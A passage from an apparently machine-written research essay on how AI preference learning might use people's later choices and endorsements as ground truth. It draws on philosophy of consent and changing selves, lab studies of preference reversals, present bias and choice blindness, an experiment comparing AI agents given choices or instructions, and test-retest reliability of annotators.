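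The obvious reply is that the girl would also be glad of a different child if she waited until her twenties, so the two predictions seem to cancel out. Harman answers that when people expect to be glad either way, they tend to infer that both choices are reasonable, and having a baby at fourteen is not. Comparing how glad she would be in each case does not help either. Harman describes a mother of four, barely making ends meet, who would be more intensely glad to have a fifth child than to have prudently avoided one, because love is a stronger feeling than prudence. By the same reasoning, a user's delight with one outcome and mild satisfaction with another do not show which she should have chosen.

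These cases don't rule out a narrower principle, that a person should do something if she would be glad to have done it and would regret not doing it. Harman doesn't settle whether this principle is true. Even if it is, an assistant could seldom observe whether both conditions hold, since each user experiences only one of the two outcomes.

People can also come to like an outcome because they have no alternative. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it forms in this way, without the person noticing. To distinguish adaptation from learning, he asks whether the preference reverses when the circumstances do. Suppose a man moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer the city. If he moves back and soon prefers the country again, his preferences merely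 followed his surroundings. If he had learned something about city life, his preference for it should survive the move.

Elster's idea can lead outsiders to dismiss any contentment that surprises them. Elizabeth Barnes criticised this tendency in 2009, when discussing deaf people who prefer their lives to hearing ones. Harman agrees that these people are making no mistake, because people can reasonably value a trait that has shaped who they are. But she also holds that being deaf is worse than being able to hear, which she acknowledges is controversial. On her view, a deaf adult's reasonable preference doesn't settle what parents should choose for a baby whom deafness has not yet shaped. Her argument implies that a tester can reject someone's later endorsement as evidence about an earlier decision without calling the endorsement irrational.

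### What accepting an outcome expresses

Even if the woman's later judgement deserves authority, her choice may not express it. Philosophers have discussed a closely related problem in debates about paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will eventually see that the restriction was wise. He called this "future-oriented consent". In *Justifying Paternalism*, Rosemary Carter (1976) extended the idea beyond parents and children. She argued that paternalism is justified if and only if it meets a condition based on actual consent, which can be given after the interference.

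Donald VanDeVeer objected that the person interfered with might die before she could consent, so luck would determine whether the interference was right. Chwang replies that luck can play the same role with advance consent, since someone may trick a surgeon into believing that a patient has agreed to an operation. If we judge the surgeon by her reasonable expectations, we should judge someone who relies on later consent the same way.

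Others doubt that later consent is necessary. Suppose a passer-by pulls a man off an unsafe bridge and the man then condemns the rescue. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that the rescue was still justified if the passer-by did not know the man would object, but that any further interference would be wrong.

Chwang's most useful point for preference learning is that consent differs from gratitude. For Chwang, consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. He can consent to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant while wishing they were going to his own. A person can also be glad of something without consenting to it. If a prankster throws a man's bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled inside, the man may be glad and still demand compensation for the bag. The woman who stays on the course may endorse it or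 may merely not mind having been put there, and her attendance record would look the same in both cases.

An intervention can also produce its own approval. A scientist could brainwash bystanders into approving of whatever he did to them, and members of a cult may raise children who later endorse their upbringing. Chwang answers that brainwashing can also produce advance consent. If the person had an opinion before the brainwashing, that opinion should carry more weight. If she had none, as with the children, the question is whether her approval came about through her own reasoning or bypassed it. He leaves the details open, and they are difficult because ordinary parents also instil many of the values by which their children later judge them. The comparison with advance consent is also incomplete. Only later consent can be caused by the act itself, so anyone who relies on later approval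 has an extra possibility to rule out.

Governments face the same difficulty when they use nudges, which steer people towards an option while leaving them free to choose another. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) asks whether this refers to their judgement before the nudge or after it. The two often agree. Luke, for example, wants to take his heart medicine but sometimes forgets, so he welcomes his doctor's reminders. Jonathan, however, liked talking on the phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings meet the standard only by his later judgement.

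The two judgements should also agree when someone wants help with self-control, but it is unclear how common that is. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, 70% said yes. The economist Robert Sugden objects that even a minor issue would justify a yes, and that the question's opening, "Many people believe", encourages agreement. He would rather see how many people use devices that restrict their own choices. At one betting company with 2.7 million online users, people used a button to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week, or one for every 900 users.

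Mary's case is harder than either man's. Whether her default health plan is cheap and limited or expensive and comprehensive, she likes it equally well and has no interest in switching. Both defaults satisfy the standard, which excludes only a plan that she would dislike once she had it. Bernheim and Rangel's cautious ranking also would not place either plan above the other.

Sugden argues that even a person's later satisfaction with a choice may not be stable. He discusses Sunstein's example of Thomas, who accepts an operation because his doctor emphasises how much he could lose without it. Sunstein assumes that Thomas will be happy with his decision. But if Thomas reads a medical website shortly before surgery that emphasises the operation's risks, he may wish he had refused. His later judgement depends on how someone presents the options, just as his earlier one did, so it cannot establish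 which presentation he should have relied on.

### When people come to care about different things

In some cases both judgements are informed and sincere, but the person's ideals have changed. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses these ideals, she should no longer regard him as the same man. In middle age he does ask, and he now knows far more about money and land than he did in his youth, which is a reason to defer to his later judgement. Parfit thinks his wife may still feel bound by her promise to the young man, and feel that the older man cannot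 release her from it.

The best reply is that this reasoning would let any young person bind their older self. In a reversed version of the story, a young landowner makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away, then becomes a socialist at fifty. Few readers would want her to stop him from giving it away. Our sympathies seem to depend on which ideals we admire, not on when he held them, so their order doesn't show which should prevail.

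Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes not to pick a winner. He treats a person as a group of selves with different values. Pettigrew wrote the book after a long period of deciding whether to adopt a child, a choice in which his current values might favour remaining child-free while his values as a parent might favour adopting. His proposal is to take a weighted average:

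U = a · u_past + b · u_present + c · u_future

Here each u is the value one self places on an outcome, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected U. Pettigrew's project page at the University of Bristol compares this to combining many climate scientists' judgements into a single estimate of future sea level.

Emigration is another of Pettigrew's examples, and invented numbers can illustrate his method. Suppose a woman currently rates staying at 7 and emigrating at 4. If she stays, her rating of staying won't change, but if she emigrates, she will come to rate her new life at 9. Leaving her past selves aside, equal weights for present and future give staying a score of 7 and emigrating 6.5, so she should stay. If her present values have a weight of only 0.3, emigrating scores 7.5, so she should go. The result changes when the present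 weight falls below 0.4. The decision therefore depends heavily on how she sets the weights, and Pettigrew devotes most of his attention to how she should set them.

The method also assumes that different selves use the same scale. If the emigrant rates everything more generously, so that her 9 means what a 7 means to the woman today, the method favors staying whenever it gives present values any weight. Her later choices can't be used to decide whether to make this correction, because they reveal only how she ranks her options. The self who loves life abroad also exists only if the woman emigrates, so anyone who can shape that self can affect the average.

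### When a later endorsement should count

Harman treats later gladness as a real but defeasible reason to think a choice was right. Gladness loses its force if it is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, comes from attachment to a particular person, or arises only because the chooser can no longer identify with who she would otherwise have become. If the woman on the statistics course is glad because she can now follow the reports at work, none of these exceptions applies, and she is glad about the thing that made the course worth taking. If she is glad because she met her closest friend there, her gladness is weaker evidence, since she might have met someone just as dear at choir.

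Sobel's criterion is an accurate understanding of the options, which is a reason to give her a trial evening at choir before asking her. Elster's comparison suggests asking her again if a place opens on the gentler course that was full. Chwang requires her to reach her approval through her own reasoning. If she keeps changing her mind, he doesn't automatically favour her latest answer. He mentions Joel Feinberg's suggestion to follow the decision she made most voluntarily.

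Shemmer adds that an ideal advisor's advice counts only if someone whom the person has reason to trust could see the justification for it, a condition that also makes sense for later selves. He imagines an informed self who converts to a religion, although the facts permit the conversion without requiring it. If that self wanted the actual person to convert too, this would not make conversion good for that person. *Internal and External Paternalism* (2023) also emphasises whether a person could recognise the authority of her supposed ideal self. The woman could have appreciated the reason "I can read the reports now" before she enrolled. The vampires' answer, that one has to become a vampire to understand, would not meet this condition.

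Sunstein is satisfied when people endorse a nudge both before and after it. When people approve of whichever default they get, he would investigate their welfare directly or look at what informed people select when they have to choose actively. For the statistics course, the second method would mean seeing what well-informed students pick when nobody has enrolled them in anything. Pettigrew would weigh the woman's endorsement alongside her earlier values, and neither would automatically prevail. Both approaches work best with a record of what she wanted before the assistant enrolled her, because by week five her memory of what she wanted may have changed to fit the outcome.

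## Laboratory experiments on reversed and revised choices

Experimenters record a person's first answer, set up the second and control almost everything in between, so they don't have to rely on her memory of what she wanted. Most experiments involve small stakes, such as a few dollars or a snack, and many last only an hour. They can still show how often a person's second answer contradicts her first, and why.

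### Choosing one gamble but pricing the other higher

Someone who would rather play one gamble than another should also want more money to give it up. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic suspected that people often break this rule, because they attend mainly to the odds when they choose between gambles and mainly to the prize when they price them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested the idea with pairs like this one:

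| Gamble | If it wins | If it loses | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male students saw pairs of gambles, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and picked the one they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price they would accept for each gamble if they owned it. Of these students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, meaning that a person switches which of two options they favour when the method of asking or the time of choice changes.

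Occasional carelessness does not explain this pattern, because it would have produced reversals in both directions about equally often. Students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of their answers, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. They also rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them, so they were not picking at random between gambles they liked equally. Their prices were stranger than their choices. On average, they asked for $3.56 more than a long shot was worth, but 7 cents less than a safe bet was worth.

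The size of the effect depended on the question. When a second group named the most they would pay for each gamble, instead of the least they would accept, 27% of answers were reversals in the predicted direction and 13% were reversals in the other. In a third experiment, 14 students with full information about the gambles played for real money on a roulette wheel and answered every question three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider, and only the last answers counted. Even so, 32% of their answers showed the predicted reversal, against 5% in the other direction.

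Economists were reluctant to accept this. David Grether and Charles Plott described their 1979 experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen reasons the result might be irrelevant to economics, including weak incentives, the order of the questions and the possibility that people behave oddly when psychologists run the experiment. They had economists run the sessions, let participants say they were indifferent, and paid some of them according to their answers. Among participants who chose the safe bet, 70% of those whose answers affected their pay priced the long shot higher, compared with 56% of those whose answers did not.

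According to Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, two later teams eliminated reversals in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) say only that one of those teams, James Cox and Grether, reduced them. It is unclear whether traders who lose money whenever their prices and choices disagree discover what they wanted all along or just learn a pricing rule that stops the losses. Either way, users of an assistant rarely get such prompt feedback.

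In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to distinguish two explanations of the reversals. People's preferences might be circular, or the pricing question might produce answers that disagree with their choices. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. The researcher then offers her a choice between each gamble and $5 in cash.

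| Long shot or $5? | Safe bet or $5? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $5 | Her preferences run in a circle |
| $5 | $5 | She overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safe bet | She underpriced the safe bet |
| $5 | Safe bet | She mispriced both gambles |

Only 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences. Nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone. In those cases, people turned down the gamble for less money than they had just said it was worth. Slovic points out that "overpricing" describes only the direction of the disagreement and does not establish that the choice was right and the price wrong.

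The researchers' explanation was that people give more weight to a feature when it is in the same units as the answer they have to give. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, so the prize has the most influence on the price people set. When Slovic and other colleagues replaced the cash prizes with non-cash ones, such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to the local cinemas, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The explanation also predicts reversals outside gambling. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one.

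### Preferences that people construct as they answer

Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, from whatever is salient at the time, rather than retrieving them from a settled attitude. Many economists had assumed that preferences exist before anyone asks about them and that people report them more or less accurately. Slovic illustrated the difference with an old joke about three baseball umpires, which Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler had used in 1990. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thought the experiments fit the third umpire best.

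A student whom Lichtenstein interviewed after the roulette experiment is an example of this. He had compared a safe bet, with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, with a long shot that had 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600. He chose the safe bet three times out of three and priced it at 400 points each time, but his final price for the long shot was 550. In the transcript published by Lichtenstein and Slovic, she explains how she could exploit him with what economists call a money pump. She would sell him the long shot for 550 points, take it back in exchange for the safe bet, which he preferred, and then buy the safe bet back for 401. She would be 149 points ahead and could start again.

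He saw the problem at once but did not want to change any of his answers. Cutting his price for the long shot to 399 would be "just to make myself look rational", he said, because he would not really sell it for that. He did not want to switch his choice either, because he would not be happier playing the long shot.

Constructed preferences can still be consistent. This student made the same choice every time and gave nearly the same prices, yet the choices conflicted with the prices. A later choice that repeats an earlier one may therefore show only that the tester asked in the same way twice. If the woman picks statistics over choir in September, a tester would learn more in October by asking how much she would pay for a place on each course than by asking her to choose again. If her prices conflicted with her choice, that would suggest that neither is a secure ground truth.

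Slovic's conclusion also has limits. He chose gambles with nearly equal average values, where a small shift of attention can change the answer. People would probably prefer winning $10 to losing it however they were asked. They most plausibly make up preferences on the spot when the options are unfamiliar and closely matched, as they may well be for a person deciding whether to keep an evening course she has barely started.

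### Choices that change as the moment approaches

People also reverse their choices when the question stays the same and only the delay changes. In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked 200 office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some snacks were healthy, such as apples and bananas, and others were chocolate bars or crisps. A week later, the researchers unexpectedly let the workers choose again. One group had been asked shortly after lunch about a snack for the same time the next week. About three-quarters of them picked something healthy in advance, but about 70% took something unhealthy on the day.

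The advance choices also depended on how the workers felt when they made them, so they were not necessarily the sensible ones. Of the workers asked in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry, 78% chose an unhealthy snack to eat late in the afternoon the following week, compared with 42% of those asked after lunch.

Read, George Loewenstein and Shobana Kalyanaraman found a similar pattern with films in 1999. Participants chose from 24 titles, which included light films such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral* and demanding ones such as *Schindler's List*. About two-thirds picked a light film for the same evening, but only 37% did for the next viewing date and 29% for the one after that. This is weaker evidence of reversal than the snack study provides, because people who want a mixture might sensibly plan a light film first and a serious one later. A later section covers film-rental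 records from real customers.

Economists explain such reversals by present bias, the extra weight on whatever is immediate that can lead the woman to choose on Sunday to stay in her Thursday class and on Thursday to leave it. The usual model is quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the benefit a person gets now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the benefits in later periods. The number δ represents ordinary impatience, which grows steadily with delay. The number β, which is below 1 for a present-biased person, reduces the value of every later benefit.

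Suppose a woman would get 3 units of enjoyment from eating an apple and 4 units of health benefit afterwards, whereas chocolate would give her 6 units of enjoyment and nothing more. Let β be 0.6 and, for simplicity, let δ be 1. A week ahead, she values the two snacks at:

apple: 0.6 × (3 + 4) = 4.2  
chocolate: 0.6 × 6 = 3.6

When the snacks are in front of her, the enjoyment is immediate and β no longer reduces it:

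apple: 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.4  
chocolate: 6

She planned to eat the apple but now takes the chocolate, though she has learned nothing new about either. If asked that same afternoon about next week's snack, she would choose the apple again. A tester who treated her choice at the moment of eating as ground truth would mark "prefers the apple" as wrong, even though she gives that answer whenever the snack is not in front of her. In this example, the later choice is the less considered one because it depends on the extra weight she briefly gives to the present.

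Real cases are less clear, because a person may also learn something as the moment approaches, such as how hungry she is. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) limited this possibility by using tedious work whose difficulty their participants already knew. The researchers used work rather than money because a person who receives money early need not spend it early, so her decisions about payment dates reveal little about when she wants to enjoy things. Students in Berkeley transcribed blurred Greek letters and filled in rows of a simplified Tetris game. They divided the tasks between two future dates. When the first date arrived, they divided them again and gave that day about 9% fewer tasks than they had planned. The researchers estimated β at about 0.9 for work and 0.97 for money.

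An estimate of 0.9 implies a modest bias. At 0.9, the woman in the snack example would still take the apple at the last moment, by 6.6 to 6. Reversals as common as those in Amsterdam would require a stronger bias, more closely matched options, or some other cause such as hunger.

Augenblick and his colleagues also let the students make their earlier division of the work more likely to count. When this was free, 59% accepted, and those students tended to be the more present-biased ones. Their choice gives a tester a reason to favor the earlier division that does not depend on the tester's own view of what is good for the students. The reason is not strong, though, because very few students would pay more than 25 cents for the commitment. A tester can sometimes avoid the problem by asking about an option that is still some way off, such as next month's classes instead of tonight's.

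### Letting people revise their answers

When a person gives two conflicting answers, researchers can ask her which she stands by. Lichtenstein tried this in her interviews with the roulette players. Of the eleven who had reversed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after she had explained the money pump, and two refused. But she pressed harder each time a student resisted, so some of the nine who changed an answer may have given in without thinking their original answers were mistaken.

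Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, designed a more neutral version, which is probably the closest laboratory equivalent of the later-choice test. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, considered six axioms, or general rules of consistent choice. Two of them come close to Samuelson's and Houthakker's requirements: removing an option that a person did not choose should not change her choice (independence of irrelevant alternatives), and her preferences should not run in a circle (transitivity). The experiment had three stages:

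1. Participants decided for each rule whether it should choose between gambles on their behalf or whether they would choose for themselves. Coloured circles stood for the gambles, so nobody could judge a rule by what it would pick in a particular case.
2. They chose among real gambles in 33 problems, many of which earlier researchers had used to make people break the rules.
3. Whenever a participant's choices broke a rule she had adopted, she saw the two side by side. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone.

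For example, a participant might choose a 20% chance of $10 from a set of three gambles. After the experimenters remove a gamble she did not choose, she might pick a 40% chance of $6 from the remaining two, although it was also in the original set. Participants who did this saw on the screen that following the rule would have led to a different choice, but not which of their answers was wrong. Any of their original or revised decisions could determine their pay.

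Participants wanted the rules to choose for them about 85% of the time, but then broke the rules about as often as people who had not adopted them. When they saw that their gambles conflicted with a rule, they changed the gambles to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%. In the few remaining cases, they changed both. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the original choices in the 47% as mistakes, because participants had strictly more information when they revised than when they first chose.

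That argument resembles the one for the later-choice test, but the experiment isolates the effect of learning that two of one's own answers disagree. Participants had not lived with the outcomes or waited long. Once they learned of the disagreements, they resolved 60% of the conflicts in favour of either the choice or the rule, but left more than a third in place.

Some participants may also have changed their choices because they thought the screen was prompting them to. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included unappealing opposites of each rule, such as one that selects C over A after a person has chosen A over B and B over C. Only about 10% of participants adopted these. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the cases where those participants then broke them. Among conflicts that people resolved by changing either their gambles or their choice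 of rule, they changed their gambles to fit the sensible rules 79% of the time and the unappealing ones 36% of the time. The 47% is therefore probably inflated by people who would follow any rule on the screen, although the gap between 79% and 36% is wide.

When Bayle and colleagues analysed the six rules separately, the sensible version of a rule prompted more revision than its opposite for only two of them, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the original statistical method, a third rule also showed this difference, but the rest did not. Similarly, in Nielsen and Rehbeck's own earlier online experiment on a rule about mixing gambles, people changed their gambles to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31%. In a new experiment with 451 people, Bayle and colleagues confirmed the results for irrelevant alternatives, though the effects were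 smaller than in the original.

They suggest that people may fail to recognise that they have broken a complicated rule, even when someone points it out. If so, a person who leaves her choice unchanged has not necessarily endorsed it, though she may also understand the rule and reject it. Bayle and colleagues cite work by Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse, who gave participants the classic arguments for the rule about mixing gambles and found that they kept breaking it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both kinds of experiment as involving some "education" or "preaching". The same concern applies whenever someone explains an inconsistency before offering a second choice, because the explanation helps produce the answer.

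An assistant could use the same method with the statistics course. It might show the woman that in August she rated free evenings above everything else but has now signed up for two classes a week, and ask whether she wants to change the rating, the classes or neither. Her reply would be most informative if she could easily understand the conflict, and if the assistant sometimes offered other users an unappealing revision to see how readily people accept whatever it suggests.

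### Coming to like what one has chosen

Making a choice can also change the preference it is supposed to measure. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate eight household items, such as a toaster and a coffee maker. He then let each woman choose one of two items as a gift and asked her to rate all eight again. The women rated the item they had chosen higher than before and the one they had turned down lower. Brehm explained this as cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of knowing that the rejected item had good points, which a person can reduce by thinking less of that item. His free-choice design became a standard method, and for half a century psychologists took the wider gap between the two items' ratings as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

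M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the gap could widen even if preferences stayed the same, because ratings are imprecise. Suppose a woman's true ratings are 7 for the coffee maker and 5 for the toaster, but she first happens to give both a 6. Asked to choose, she will probably take the coffee maker, because she likes it more. Her next ratings will, on average, be closer to 7 and 5. The gap has grown from 0 to 2 without any change in what she wants, because her choice reflected a preference that the first ratings had missed.

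Chen and Risen had some participants rate the options twice before choosing. Their choices could not have influenced either rating, yet the gap between the option they later chose and the one they rejected still widened from the first rating to the second. To measure the effect of choosing, researchers therefore have to subtract this widening from the widening seen in the usual order, where participants choose between the two ratings.

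Other researchers removed the problem by using choices that contained no information about preferences. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) told participants that they were choosing between holiday destinations whose names flashed on a screen too briefly to read. Nothing meaningful had appeared, and the computer assigned the "choices" afterwards. Participants still gave higher ratings than before to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not when they knew the computer had chosen. A meta-analysis of 43 studies with suitable controls, by Maya Enisman and colleagues (2021), found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Chen and Risen were right about the flaw, but choosing does seem to alter preferences moderately.

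The change can also last for years. In 2012 Sharot and colleagues contacted participants two and a half to three years after they had chosen between holiday destinations and found that the effect was still there. A tester may therefore be unable to remove the influence of an early choice by waiting. If the woman ticked "statistics" in September, part of her liking for it in October may come from having ticked it.

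In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but on some trials he used a card trick to hand them the rejected one instead. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

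Misleading people about what they had chosen also affected their later choices. In a follow-up published in 2014, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked participants to choose again between the same pairs of faces. People who had missed a swap became more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected, and they also rated it more highly. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that secretly altering people's answers to a political questionnaire shifted their attitudes, and that some of the shift remained a week later. Researchers have since looked for choice blindness among people who label data for AI training, which the next section covers.

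These results suggest that the later-choice test could confirm an estimate that was originally wrong. If an assistant tells the woman that she prefers statistics, or reminds her that she "chose" a course in which it enrolled her, she may find reasons to agree and then act on them. The effect on her may be smaller than in the experiments, because people care more about how they spend their evenings than about faces or holiday destinations. A tester can reduce the effect by withholding the forecast until she has chosen and by telling her accurately who made the first decision.

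### Learning from instructions and from choices

If people construct some preferences as they answer and misdescribe others, an AI system might do better by watching what they choose than by asking them what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared these two approaches in an online experiment with 267 American adults.

Each participant first chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still in view, she wrote instructions for an AI agent that would later choose between similar gambles for her. The agent's decisions could determine her bonus, so she had a reason to write the instructions carefully. She then chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the agent. Ellis and Huang gave her earlier choices to one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 and her instructions to another, and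 asked both to predict her new choices.

| Information given to the AI agent | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The AI agent did only three percentage points better with observed choices than with written instructions. Two well-selected choices were enough to match the instructions, but two easy ones fell short because nearly everyone answers easy questions alike, so the answers reveal little about the individual. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, reached 75%, so the AI agent was probably using most of the information in those choices.

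The result for AI-written instructions suggests that words can convey nearly as much information as choices, but participants had trouble finding the right words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, against 1,546 for the AI-written versions, and they used "highest" and "chance" far more often, where the AI wrote about expected value. Participants also could not reliably tell which source would serve them better. When they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them and one was more accurate, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which was not reliably better than guessing.

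Results varied widely between participants. The agent that learned from choices did better for 46% of them, the agent that followed instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The choice-based agent had its largest advantage with people whose choices violated the standard theory of rational choice. For instance, someone may prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Under that theory, dividing both chances by four should not change her preference. People whose preference does change seem to find their attitude to risk hard to put into words.

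The revision experiments only partly support the objection that here, as in Suleymanov's model, an agent that copies people's mistakes scores well. The pattern in the example breaks the rule about mixing gambles, and Bayle and colleagues found no sign that people regard violations of that rule as mistakes. A stronger limitation is that both sets of choices came from a single session of about 27 minutes, so the study tests whether an agent can predict a person's next choices and provides little evidence about what she would choose after a month.

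The instructions and the earlier choices led Claude to different predictions for 25% of the new gambles. Each new problem had only two options, so one of the two predictions had to be right, and the three-point gap in accuracy implies that the predictions based on choices were right in roughly 56% of these conflicts and those based on instructions in 44%. When Ellis and Huang gave Claude both sources at once, it followed the written instructions in 67% of the conflicting cases. GPT-5.4, which they tested as a robustness check, followed the instructions in 49% of its own conflicts. Ellis and Huang suggest that the models differ because Anthropic's training places more emphasis than OpenAI's on what users explicitly ask for. If so, a user whose words and choices disagree may get a different answer depending on which company's model she uses, without either model asking her which she meant.

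## Repeated judgements by people who label data for AI training

Ellis and Huang's participants chose gambles for themselves, with their own bonus at stake. Annotators who compare answers to help train a chat assistant judge on behalf of future users. They usually judge each pair of answers only once, so nobody learns whether they would make the same choice a week later.

The simplest form of the later-choice test is to ask an annotator the same question again, with the same options, when she has learned nothing new about them. Test-retest reliability is how often a person gives the same answer on different occasions. A single answer is poor ground truth if reliability is low, and it may still be wrong if reliability is high, because an annotator can misread a question the same way twice or simply remember what she said.

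### Choosing between the same two patients again

Some of the most careful studies of repeated answers concern kidney transplants, because researchers hope that AI systems could help to allocate organs in line with people's moral views. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. One study had 30 participants and another had 82, and they answered 60 questions a session for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise the questions.

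Individual participants were more consistent about pairs of patients on which nearly everyone agreed. In the larger study, they gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time for these pairs, compared with 86% to 88% for pairs that divided the participants. In one such divisive pair, one patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The other would gain twenty years and could work longer hours afterwards, but was obese and had waited only three years. The answers split 53 to 47, and on average participants departed from their usual answer about one time in seven. Misplaced clicks are an unlikely cause, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time.

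Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with eight features per patient and up to five sessions. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. They saw each repeated question twice a session and departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

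On the hardest questions, an instability of 20% put participants more than halfway from perfect consistency to guessing. A participant's "usual" answer is whichever one she gave more often, so even someone who tossed a coin would give her usual answer more than half the time on average. Over six to ten repetitions, she would depart from it only 34% to 38% of the time.

Participants changed their answers more often when their other choices implied little preference between the two patients, when they considered more features and, to a small extent, when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. They are probably right that carelessness is not the whole explanation, since careless people would also change their answers on easy questions. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts more reversals between options with similar scores, so the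 link with difficulty also fits a person whose preferences are fixed and whose answers vary randomly around them.

To find out whether people also changed how they decided, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session and measured how similar each person's models were across sessions. They then divided participants at the median by how stable their repeated answers were, and separately by how stable their fitted models were.

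| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features, and relied more and more on the most important |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then narrowed them down |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Went on weighing many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing how much each one counted |

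Dividing people at the median always labels about half of them unstable, so these numbers don't show how common instability is. A model fitted to 60 noisy answers will also vary from session to session even if a person's priorities stay the same, so some of the 153 people in the bottom row may never have changed their priorities.

The participants who came to use fewer features pose a problem for the later-choice test. If they had worked out what mattered to them, a developer should prefer their later answers, but if they had got tired and taken a shortcut, the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues think choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and they recommend also collecting people's reasons. They also note that their participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions over a few days, so doctors, or the same people a year later, might behave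 differently.

### How inconsistency limits accuracy

Neural networks that learned from each participant's own answers made more mistakes with inconsistent people. For one type of network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because nobody can reliably predict an answer that varies at random.

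Suppose an annotator chooses between two answers. She gives one of them, her dominant answer, with probability p, and the other with probability 1 − p. A perfect model of her dominant answer predicts it every time, so it is right about a new choice with probability p. Two sittings agree if she gives the dominant answer both times or the other answer both times:

P(model is right) = p  
P(two sittings agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

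If an annotator gives her dominant answer with probability p = 0.8, roughly the figure for the hardest kidney questions, a model that always predicts that answer scores 80%, while her own answers in two sittings agree 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time. Her previous answer predicts her next one less well than her dominant answer does because the previous answer is itself noisy. A developer who expected 100% would keep trying to improve a model that could not get any better. One who took 68% as the human limit would stop too early, at a model that scored 70%.

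A tester who knows only the rate of agreement, a, can work backwards to the ceiling:

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

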